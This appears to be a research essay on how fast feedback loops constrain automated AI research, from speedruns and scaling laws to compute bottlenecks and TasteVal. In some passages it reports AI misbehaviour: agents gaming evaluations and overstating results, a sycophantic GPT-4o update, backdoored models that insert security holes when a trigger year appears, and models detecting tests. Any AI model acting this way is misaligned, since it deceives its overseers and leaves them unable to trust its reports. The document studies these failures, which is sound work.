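Real projects fall well short of these totals. At the pace it kept over its ten weeks, the image-model project would complete about 780 jobs a year instead of 3,500. People lose even more cycles on short runs, because a researcher who reads results once a day gets one cycle a day whether the run took five minutes or twelve hours.

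The NanoGPT speedrun shows how little the length of a run can matter when people direct the research. In this public contest, entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time, and so the length of later experiments, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Yet a new record came only about once every nine days, so progress depended much more on people finding good ideas and the time to try them than on waiting for runs.

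### Loops that run without people

The best-known automated loop is autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits a training program, runs it for five minutes, keeps the change if the validation loss falls, and repeats. Fortune (2026) reports the results of Karpathy's two-day run, and SkyPilot later ran the same loop on 16 chips. Ning and colleagues built a larger system in which ten agents each specialised in one part of the training recipe and shared a record of every trial. A version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes has also become a test for agents, as in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026).

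| Loop | Trials | Time | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's autoresearch | 700 | 2 days | 20 improvements, which made a larger model train 11% faster | Fortune |
| Autoresearch on 16 chips | About 910 | 8 hours | 2.9% lower loss | SkyPilot |
| Ten specialist agents | 900 | About 50 hours at the pace of the first 200 trials | 0.8% lower loss | Ning and colleagues |
| Speedrun with two agents | About 10,000 | 2 weeks | Record cut from 2,990 steps to 2,930 | Prime Intellect |

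Most trials in these loops fail. In Karpathy's run, about one experiment in 35 led to an improvement. Across three tasks, Ning and colleagues recorded 1,197 trials, of which 45 produced an improvement worth keeping. Another 592 ran properly but did not help, and the remaining 560 crashed, broke a limit on size or time, or missed a required accuracy. A 4% success rate is tolerable for a system that tests 18 ideas an hour, though it would discourage a person who tests one a day.

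The gains also shrink quickly. SkyPilot's agent made about three-quarters of its total improvement in its first 200 experiments and almost none in its last 200. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 speedrun attempts by 18 models without internet access. The best attempt, by Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in 8.7 days, compared with 2,600 for the best human entry. The model made half of its gain on the first day and needed more than a week for the other half.

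People sometimes intervene in work described as unattended. In the two-week speedrun, they stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents but also to restart them or enforce the rules. During the first session, Claude Code was idle for about 22 hours because it kept stopping to ask for directions, despite instructions not to. Codex kept working, but it first tested a close variant of one idea about 74 hours after first testing the idea itself. These delays were far longer than the experiments, which used an average of 1.4 chip-hours per run, or about ten minutes on a machine with eight chips.

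By March 2026, the official history of the original speedrun also credited four of its 77 records to AI systems, each alongside a person. One of these, *Aster* (2026), reduced the time from 96.8 seconds to 95.2 in eight iterations. That is few, but as METR points out, the history lists only the ideas that worked, and nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed before most of the AI records.

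### How many runs does it take to trust a result?

Training usually starts from random parameter values and goes through the data in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Training the same model again with a different seed gives a slightly different validation loss, so a small improvement may be due only to the seed.

Under the sample-size rule, a researcher needs 16 runs with a change and 16 without it to reliably detect an improvement as large as the standard deviation between seeds. At five minutes each, the 32 runs take 2 hours and 40 minutes on one chip. Detecting an improvement half as large takes 128 runs, or almost eleven hours, and detecting one a tenth as large takes 3,200 runs, or eleven days. If each run took 2.5 hours, even the 32-run comparison would take more than three days on one machine.

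Loops that keep a change after one good run skip this step, so luck can inflate their scores. If an agent tries 100 useless changes once each, the luckiest will on average appear about two and a half times the seed noise better than it is. Karpathy's improvements can't all have been luck of this kind, because together they also sped up the larger model.

The speedrun for agents has a stricter rule. To claim a record, an agent must train its recipe with eight fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859, instead of the nominal target of 3.28. Prime Intellect says that a recipe that only matches the nominal target would pass by luck roughly once in a thousand tries. This implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.0013. To have an 80% chance of passing, a recipe's true average loss has to be about 1.4 standard deviations below 3.28.

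Running every idea eight times would be wasteful, so the stronger models first tried an idea once, repeated borderline results with three seeds, and used all eight only when the idea looked likely to work. Many agents also found that they could compare two recipes with fewer runs by using the same seed for both. This removes much of the noise, because results vary much less between runs with the same recipe and seed than between seeds. They still vary a little because the chips do not always do their arithmetic in the same order. If the remaining noise is a third as large as the original, the comparison needs only a ninth as many runs, though it is wise to check the better recipe on other seeds.

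Running more seeds does not correct an unfair comparison. SkyPilot's agent worked out for itself that identical settings scored about 0.005 better on a newer type of chip, which fitted 9% more training steps into each five-minute run. Between roughly its 420th and 700th experiments, the best score improved by only 0.003, so some of that late progress may have come from the chips. The agent began to confirm promising changes on the newer chips.

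An experiment on a language model may take minutes, but comparing the agents that design such experiments takes days and is noisier. Prime Intellect found that two attempts by the same model, with the same software, ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. If that is the typical gap, the standard deviation is about 48 steps. Reliably detecting a difference of 48 steps between two agents would then take 16 day-long attempts by each, using eight chips per attempt.

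### What more chips can and cannot shorten

Runs with different seeds can all happen at once, so with 16 chips, the comparison that took 2 hours and 40 minutes takes ten minutes. A research programme is harder to speed up because some ideas come only from earlier results. A rough lower limit on its length is

time ≥ *t* × max(*R*, *E*/*N*)

where *t* is the time per cycle, *E* is the number of experiments, *N* is the number that can run at once, and *R* is the length of the longest chain in which each experiment depends on the one before.

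Suppose a programme needs 900 six-minute experiments, including a chain of 20 in which each depends on the result of the one before. Run one at a time, the experiments take 90 hours. Running 16 at once cuts this to less than six hours, and running 45 at once cuts it to two. More chips would not reduce it further, because the chain itself takes two hours. If each experiment took six days instead, the chain would take 120 days, however many chips the laboratory owned.

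In practice, the speed-up is smaller than the number of chips. SkyPilot's 16 chips completed about 90 valid experiments an hour, nine times as many as one chip. The company says the agent reached its best result in 8 hours instead of 72, but the 72 hours come from a simulation. That is exactly nine times as long, so the simulation probably assumes that an agent running one experiment at a time would need just as many experiments. It might need fewer, because it could learn from every result before choosing the next test. Ning and colleagues measured the speed-up directly and found that ten specialist agents completed eight times as many trials an hour as one agent. The agents lost some time because they shared chips, a queue and a record.

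Ning and colleagues also provide some evidence about how much the order of experiments matters. A single agent lowered the loss by 0.52% in 200 trials, which took about 88 hours. Ten agents with no special roles lowered it by 0.60% in the same number of trials, which took about 12 hours. Working in parallel evidently did not make each trial much less useful, though each setup was run only once. Feedback did matter, since the specialists lowered the loss by 0.73% with the shared record of earlier trials, while agents without it lowered it by only 0.33%.

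Parallel teams may need fewer experiments, because they explore different directions. In *AutoScientists* (2026), three teams of agents working on model design, training schedules and parameter updates reached a given loss in 34 five-minute experiments, while a single agent needed 65. Safdar and Saadeldin instead ran one experiment at a time, so that the agent could tell which change had caused which result. This made the search cautious, because the rule of keeping only immediate improvements favoured small, safe changes. One early idea produced about 80% of the total gain on the first set of images.

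Choosing experiments well can also reduce how many are needed. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a tree of research plans and decides which branch to pursue. The chance of choosing a branch is proportional to its average past score raised to a power. That power is 1 divided by the share of the budget left, up to a maximum of 10. At the start, a branch with twice the average score of another is twice as likely to be chosen, and near the end it is about a thousand times as likely. On 12 AI research tasks, the system's average score was 10.3% higher than autoresearch's, with about half as many attempts. Both systems had the same token budget, which did not count chip time, so needing fewer attempts helps most when each one involves a long training run.

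An agent can also try an idea in a quick simulation before testing it in a training run. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes models that first tested new parameter-update rules on artificial data. Such a simulation is another proxy measure, and it sometimes misleads. In one case Prime Intellect describes, the model Kimi K3 found settings that looked almost perfect in a small calculation but made the real training run slightly worse.

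More chips can also shorten a single training run by splitting the work within each step, though the steps still have to happen in order. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP a second per chip, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about two months on 50,000 chips and one month on 100,000, if each step contains enough data to keep them all busy. But a developer cannot learn from a run until it has produced a result, so five frontier runs at the economic limit, each based on lessons from the last, would take more than three and a half years. Developers therefore test most ideas on much smaller models, which saves time only if the small runs predict what will work in the large one.

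## Do short AI experiments predict what works at full scale?

A training run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP takes about nine hours on eight chips. If its result correctly predicts how a change would affect a frontier model, the researcher has an answer the same day. Otherwise, the researcher discovers the mistake only in the large run.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

Researchers predict the results of large runs with scaling laws, formulas that relate the computation used in training to the loss. A common form is

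loss = *E* + *A* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>

where *C* is the training computation and *E* is the loss that no amount of computation can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A* and *b* describe how large the rest of the loss is and how fast it falls.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted such a law to small language models. They took *E* to be 1.9 and found a *b* of 0.093. Their models reached a loss of about 5.3 at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, which is 3.4 above *E*, so the law is roughly

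loss = 1.9 + 3.4 × (*C* / 10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>−0.093</sup>

Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the part of the loss above 1.9 by about 19%. The formula gives a loss of 3.69 at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and 2.66 at 10<sup>22</sup>. To judge a new method, a researcher can fit one curve to runs that use it and another to runs that don't, then compare the losses the curves predict at the size of the final run.

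Small errors in *b* matter over such distances. If *b* were 0.100, the predicted loss at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would be 2.58. That is close to the original prediction, but reaching it under the original law would take more than three times as much computation. Errors partly cancel when both curves come from similar runs, but a long extrapolation still can't reliably detect a method that saves 10% of the computation.

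Shorter extrapolations have worked well. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. Such predictions are most reliable for a model's loss, which is a proxy for what the model can do.

### Carrying settings to a larger model

A good method can look bad in a large model only because its settings are wrong. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Wider layers add up more inputs, so the same change to every parameter changes the layer's output more. A learning rate that suits a small model can therefore make a large one unstable.

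A method called μTransfer adjusts for this. According to *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026), it lets researchers reuse settings on models of a different width without tuning them again. With Adam, a widely used optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), the learning rate for the internal layers is inversely proportional to their width. If 0.01 works best at a width of 256, a model 16 times as wide should use about 0.0006.

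The right adjustment depends on the optimizer. For Muon, a newer optimizer, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) gives a learning rate proportional to √(outputs/inputs) for each layer. A layer with as many outputs as inputs therefore needs no adjustment, however wide it is.

Researchers can also measure the best learning rate at several small sizes and fit a formula to the results. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) did this with five combinations of model size and amount of data. Both approaches take extra runs or theoretical work, but far less computation than tuning the largest model directly.

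### Methods that fade and methods that grow

Some methods help small models much more than large ones. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, carefully tuned ten optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best optimizers trained the smallest models 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice, but the largest only 1.1 times as fast. A laboratory that tested only the smallest models would expect to save 29% of its computation, but would save only about 9% on the largest.

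Some of this loss may come from poor settings rather than from the optimizers themselves. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains* reports that similar optimizers keep their advantage at larger sizes when researchers carry the settings over correctly from small models.

Optimizer rankings can also change at larger scale. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Signum and Lion did worse as models grew, while MARS rose to second place in a test on a model with 583 million parameters. That test also used larger batches of data, which suit MARS, so model size was not the only cause of its rise.

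Other methods may be useless in small models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that training on human ratings, or training a model to reason before answering, would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2. Both became important for much larger models. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem, that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

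Even a scaling law can mislead if it comes from runs that are too small. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of their extra computation on larger models and relatively little on more data. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later research attributed the mistake partly to the small models used and to how the OpenAI researchers counted parameters. The two rules work about equally well at small sizes, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the older one at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP wastes nearly three-quarters of the computation.

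### How much algorithmic progress depends on scale?

An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but together they gave only a 7.9-fold improvement because they overlapped. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test still left the total below 100-fold.

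They then compared two designs at a range of sizes. The older one, the LSTM, reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can look directly at all the earlier words. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. By contrast, removing most of the improvements made since 2017 hardly changed how fast a transformer's loss fell with scale.

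Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, gives these gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | Yes |
| All other changes combined | 2.6× | No |
| Total | About 3,360× | |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions may therefore have come from using a few inventions in ever larger runs.

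These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the runs stopped at about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, or less for LSTMs. It also notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training computation, which scale dependence doesn't explain well.

Small runs might still have identified the transformer as the better design, since it was far ahead even at the smallest sizes. Researchers would have badly underestimated its value from those runs, but to choose between two designs they mainly need to know which is better. A series of small runs also showed that the advantage grew with size. The greatest danger is that a loop that tests ideas at one small size will discard a method that makes small models worse but large ones better. Karpathy's automated experiments did produce improvements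 that carried over to a larger model, though not one of frontier size.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, agree that progress has favoured large runs but offer another explanation. Researchers may have found methods for large runs because growing computing budgets made those methods worth looking for. If budgets stopped growing, researchers or AI systems might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

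Patel and Han trained models with the methods and public data sets of different years, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Measured by scores on fairly easy benchmarks, better data made training 12 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. But Patel and Han warn that filtering out poor text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from a wider range of material. Many model improvements are also valuable mainly because they keep very large runs stable. The relative value of better data and better models could therefore be quite different at full scale.

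### What if researchers need large experiments?

If researchers must test ideas in large experiments, hiring more of them soon stops helping much because they have to share the same chips. AI systems that do researchers' work would have the same limit.

The severity of the bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. With an elasticity of 2, a laboratory minimizing its costs would use about 2% more compute per researcher. With an elasticity of zero, it would keep the same ratio, just as a bus company needs one driver per bus no matter how much it pays them.

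Economists often use this formula:

speed of progress = [½ × *K*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½ × *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

*K* is compute and *L* is research labour, both set to 1 today, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − *ρ*). The equal weights are an assumption. When *ρ* is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, so with compute fixed at 1 the speed cannot exceed 2<sup>−1/*ρ*</sup>. The table shows how much faster progress would be with more labour and the same compute.

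| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1.00 | 3.2× | 32× | No limit |

An elasticity below 1 therefore puts a ceiling on progress, but just below 1 the ceiling hardly matters at first.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee. With compute as the input, their estimate was 2.58, which means labour can readily replace compute.

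The second calculation assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The relevant input is then the number of experiments near the frontier:

experiments = *x* × research compute / compute for training the main models

Here *x* accounts for experiments being smaller than full size. If a run a thousandth of full size is good enough, *x* is 1,000. With this input, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

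The value of *x* does not affect either estimate as long as it stays fixed. The crucial question is therefore whether the ratio of experiment size to frontier run size can keep shrinking as frontier runs grow.

The data cannot settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff figures also included people who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

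### Arguments against a tight bottleneck

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips does not. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. This helps only if researchers can keep learning from experiments on those models as the best models improve.

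Davidson adds that experiments near the frontier have already become scarcer, because the largest training runs grew much faster over the past decade than the world's supply of AI chips. Yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against a severe bottleneck, but it is not conclusive, because the number of researchers also grew and, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the growth of training runs by itself produced much of the measured progress.

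Estimates from other industries may also be a poor guide. Davidson cites a figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies that unlimited labour would make progress about six times as fast. Such studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, whereas AI could increase research labour by orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them better. Davidson mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at the company. Although the sample is tiny, this is a reason to think that better judgement could save a lot of compute.

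Better researchers could find bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and learn more from each result. Eth and Davidson also suggest focusing on improvements that need little training, such as better instructions or software tools for an existing model. But they acknowledge that each increase in the size of runs may have given researchers new easy discoveries to make. With a fixed amount of compute, that source of easy discoveries would end.

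Adding labour could speed up research only slightly, even if there is no ceiling on its contribution. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, and gives labour between 12% and 35% of the weight. If the weights on labour and compute add up to 1, ten times as much labour makes research only 1.3 to 2.2 times as productive. But labour's share barely changes METR's forecast, because compute also grows quickly in the model.

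Laboratories could measure the effect by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute. As a cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### What developers learn only after release

A large training run still doesn't show how people will use the model. Developers can find out within days which of two versions users prefer, but a company may need months to find out whether the model saves it money. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A developer that releases a new model every few months can't wait for effects that are so slow to appear and so hard to detect.

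Quick feedback from users can also mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in tests and in a small user trial. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and people often approve of flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the test and trial results.

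Other failures appear only in longer conversations, so a test made up of single questions cannot reveal them. Soon after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, users found that it could become hostile or declare its love for them. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and limited users to five questions per conversation.

Rare failures take many tests to find. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 1% chance of catching it. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million conversations without a failure. In a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, about 100 such failures would occur daily, though its operators would still have to recognise them.

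Misuse is harder to sample because people who misuse a model change their methods and try to avoid notice. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. A lab can hire people to attack a model before release, but it cannot know whether they will think of the methods criminals will use.

Developers can turn some of what happens after release into training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow the growth of AI capabilities but probably not stop it from accelerating. It responds to the objection that AI would need millions of examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect.

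### Does safety research have a longer loop?

Much safety research gets feedback as quickly as any other AI research. A team can train a filter to block requests for help with weapons, then measure the same day how many harmful requests get through and how many harmless ones it blocks. Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and see whether a safety method finds or removes it, without waiting for the flaw to arise naturally.

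Results from safety experiments on small models, like those from capability experiments, may not hold at larger scale. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Testing only small models would have made the training look more effective than it was on large ones.

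The slow part of safety research is finding out whether a method works on the dangers that matter most. A single clear demonstration can show capabilities researchers that a new ability exists, but safety researchers often have to interpret an absence of harm. A year without visible problems may mean that the method works, that the model is not yet capable of serious harm, or that nobody has noticed the harm. A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. The most worrying failures may appear only in models more capable than any that exist today, and developers cannot responsibly wait for a disaster to find out whether their methods work.

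Safety research therefore probably has a longer feedback loop when it has to establish that a powerful model is safe, but not in its everyday experiments. If AI speeds up capabilities research first, researchers would also have less time to learn from each generation of models before the next one arrives. Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden gains in capability would leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place.

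## Can AI research be automated with short feedback?

Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed that a transformative model would have to do almost everything people do at a computer, including scientific research. By 2022 Cotra thought it might be enough to automate most machine-learning research and engineering work, because the resulting systems could help build the ones that automate everything else.

Suppose the field is ten years away from building an AI scientist. If it first builds AI systems that develop AI ten times as fast, the same work takes one year. These systems should also be easier to build than an AI scientist, since they have to master one field instead of all of them. Cotra therefore lowered her estimates of the model size and training horizon required.

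### Why AI research might suit short-horizon training

Cotra had several reasons to think that AI research needs less slow feedback than other fields:

- Human examples are plentiful. Developers can train on public code, their companies' private code, recordings of engineers at work, and exercises that slightly smaller models have written. Code also contains most of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that led to it. A model that has seen far more examples than any person may have little left to learn on the job.
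- Tests are quick. Programs divide into small parts that developers can test separately, and many machine-learning experiments take minutes or hours.
- Brute-force search can replace some insight. A model can try thousands of small changes to a network's design, its scoring rule or its optimizer, and keep the ones that work.

One reader argued that small changes are the easy discoveries, and that a system that finds them through such a search might never make training ten times as efficient or invent a new learning algorithm. Inventing one is more like research in other sciences, where nobody can list the possibilities in advance.

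Another reader objected that compute is scarcer than labour. Recent records on two benchmarks that had surprised forecasters came from fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques and a huge amount of compute. Replacing the researchers would not get more out of the same compute. The reader did think that labour limited progress on the specialised software for training very large models, but companies keep much of that code private, so a model has fewer examples to learn from.

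### Coding and everyday research tasks

Cotra's expectations about coding have held up well, though recent progress was faster than even Cotra expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra recalls forecasting that METR's time horizon for software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By November the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, close to the top of that range.

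Real research tasks have proved harder. OpenAI estimates that when its researchers gave its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

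Agents fail at about half of these short tasks, even though METR finds that they succeed at about half of week-long ones. Length alone therefore doesn't determine how hard a research task is for an agent. The difference is probably that METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, while a researcher's request may depend on unwritten knowledge about the company's code and plans.

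OpenAI's figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of progress because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' improvement if researchers give them harder work as they improve, and overstates it if researchers have learned which requests agents handle well.

Even a high success rate on short tasks can leave people with plenty to do. If a project consisted of four such tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, agents would complete it without help only about 4% of the time. Researchers can catch and correct the failures, so the agents still save labour, but someone has to recognise a failure when it happens.

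### Do agents find more than small changes?

Agents have mostly found small changes so far, but these can be valuable in neglected areas. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, from forecasting forest carbon to designing RNA. Each run had eight chips and 12 hours. At least one agent beat the published best on every benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved the results by 10.4% on average.

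The agents mostly adjusted learning rates, made models larger, or replaced one standard component with another. On one task with images of Mars, Opus raised the accuracy score from 16.5 to 30.4, largely by switching to a different well-known object detector. These kinds of changes would probably help a frontier laboratory much less, because it has usually tried the well-known options.

Quick scores also gave the agents a chance to cheat. In a pilot study, Zhong and colleagues let agents work directly on the original research code, and the agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks. Some reported only favourable parts of the test data, and others wrote the final answers into the program. The main study hid the test data and used a separate agent for scoring, and its auditors found no further cases.

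*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could find a more substantial idea. The agents had to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for the models to have seen it. Despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, and they overstated their results in their write-ups.

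GPT-5.6 Sol is much better at carrying out existing methods. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* (2026) reports that Sol post-trained another model on its own from a fairly vague prompt. Developers already have much experience with post-training, so the job required skill but didn't depend on discovering anything new.

However, the comparison with SDPO is harsh because it sets one attempt by an agent against a human success chosen in hindsight. Most human teams with the same budget would probably also have failed to match it. Two newer models that already knew about SDPO did better than the others but still did not fully solve the task, so finding the idea was only part of the difficulty.

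In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole projects. They used two questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, so the answers could not be in the models' training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both papers. A second model with different software failed in the same ways. Two questions is a very small sample, but judgement by people who know the problem is closer to how research works than a benchmark score is.

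### Do laboratories see a speed-up?

If short feedback were enough to automate most AI research, laboratories should already be progressing faster. Their reports disagree on whether they are, partly because the laboratories measure different things.

Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up as of October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's own index of model capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

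Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's senior leaders, sounded more positive a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview in which he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements may be true, since AI could contribute a lot to each new model without making the models improve faster than before. But the October report deserves more weight because it rests on a measurement rather than an executive's judgement.

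OpenAI's models seem to have improved faster since early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR used OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict company code they haven't seen. The loss, a measure of prediction error, has fallen about seven times as fast since then as it did from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

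This is good evidence that something changed at OpenAI, but not that automated researchers caused it. More compute, better data or a few good human ideas could have had the same effect. Loss on code is also a proxy, and it can fall quickly if a company trains on more material that resembles its own code.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That percentage doesn't measure how important each decision was. If Claude makes 95 choices about which setting to test next and a person makes five about what the project is for, the person may still determine most of the project's value.

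### Research taste

Those five decisions depend on research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile questions and experiments and interpreting the results. Taste is the part of AI research most likely to need long feedback loops, but researchers get feedback on some of its components much sooner than on others.

| Part of research taste | Example | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting results | Is this improvement real or luck? | Minutes to days, by repeating the run |
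| Designing experiments | Which change should come next? | Minutes to days on small models |
| Choosing problems | Is this line of research worth a year? | Months or years |

Feedback on which problems to choose is slow even in a field with quick experiments. A researcher who tried in 2019 to train GPT-2 to reason before answering would probably have gotten poor results quickly. Those results would have been correct for GPT-2, but the researcher would have had to wait about five years to learn that the idea worked very well for larger models.

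Most tests of research judgement have models rank finished papers, or check whether the models' ideas resemble papers that later became influential. This avoids waiting to see how research turns out, but a model may recognise a famous result rather than judge it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead had models choose experiments whose results nobody knew yet.

### How TasteVal works

TasteVal consists of eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist harmful prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models cannot train on them. To separate taste from coding skill, they divide each attempt between two agents. The "Researcher", the model under test, describes an experiment in words. The "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the result. The Researcher then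 plans the next experiment.

An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. The Researcher sees its score on one set of data, and its final result comes from another set that it never sees. It can think for any length of time between experiments, within the 120 hours.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research. The experts had the same budget and the same Coder, and could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The main measure is

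compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needs / chip-hours the model needs

to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever did worse. If the model reaches the expert's final score after 20 of its 40 hours, its multiplier is 2. Doubling a researcher's taste in this sense has the same effect as making the chip twice as fast.

### What TasteVal found

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The range is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of them. Still, the result is good evidence that a model can choose small experiments at least as well as an expert. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

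The compute multiplier of the best models has also started growing much faster. It doubled about every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025, and about every 3 months after that. But the quality of their final results, measured without regard to compute, has doubled every 14.6 months and shows no sign of acceleration.

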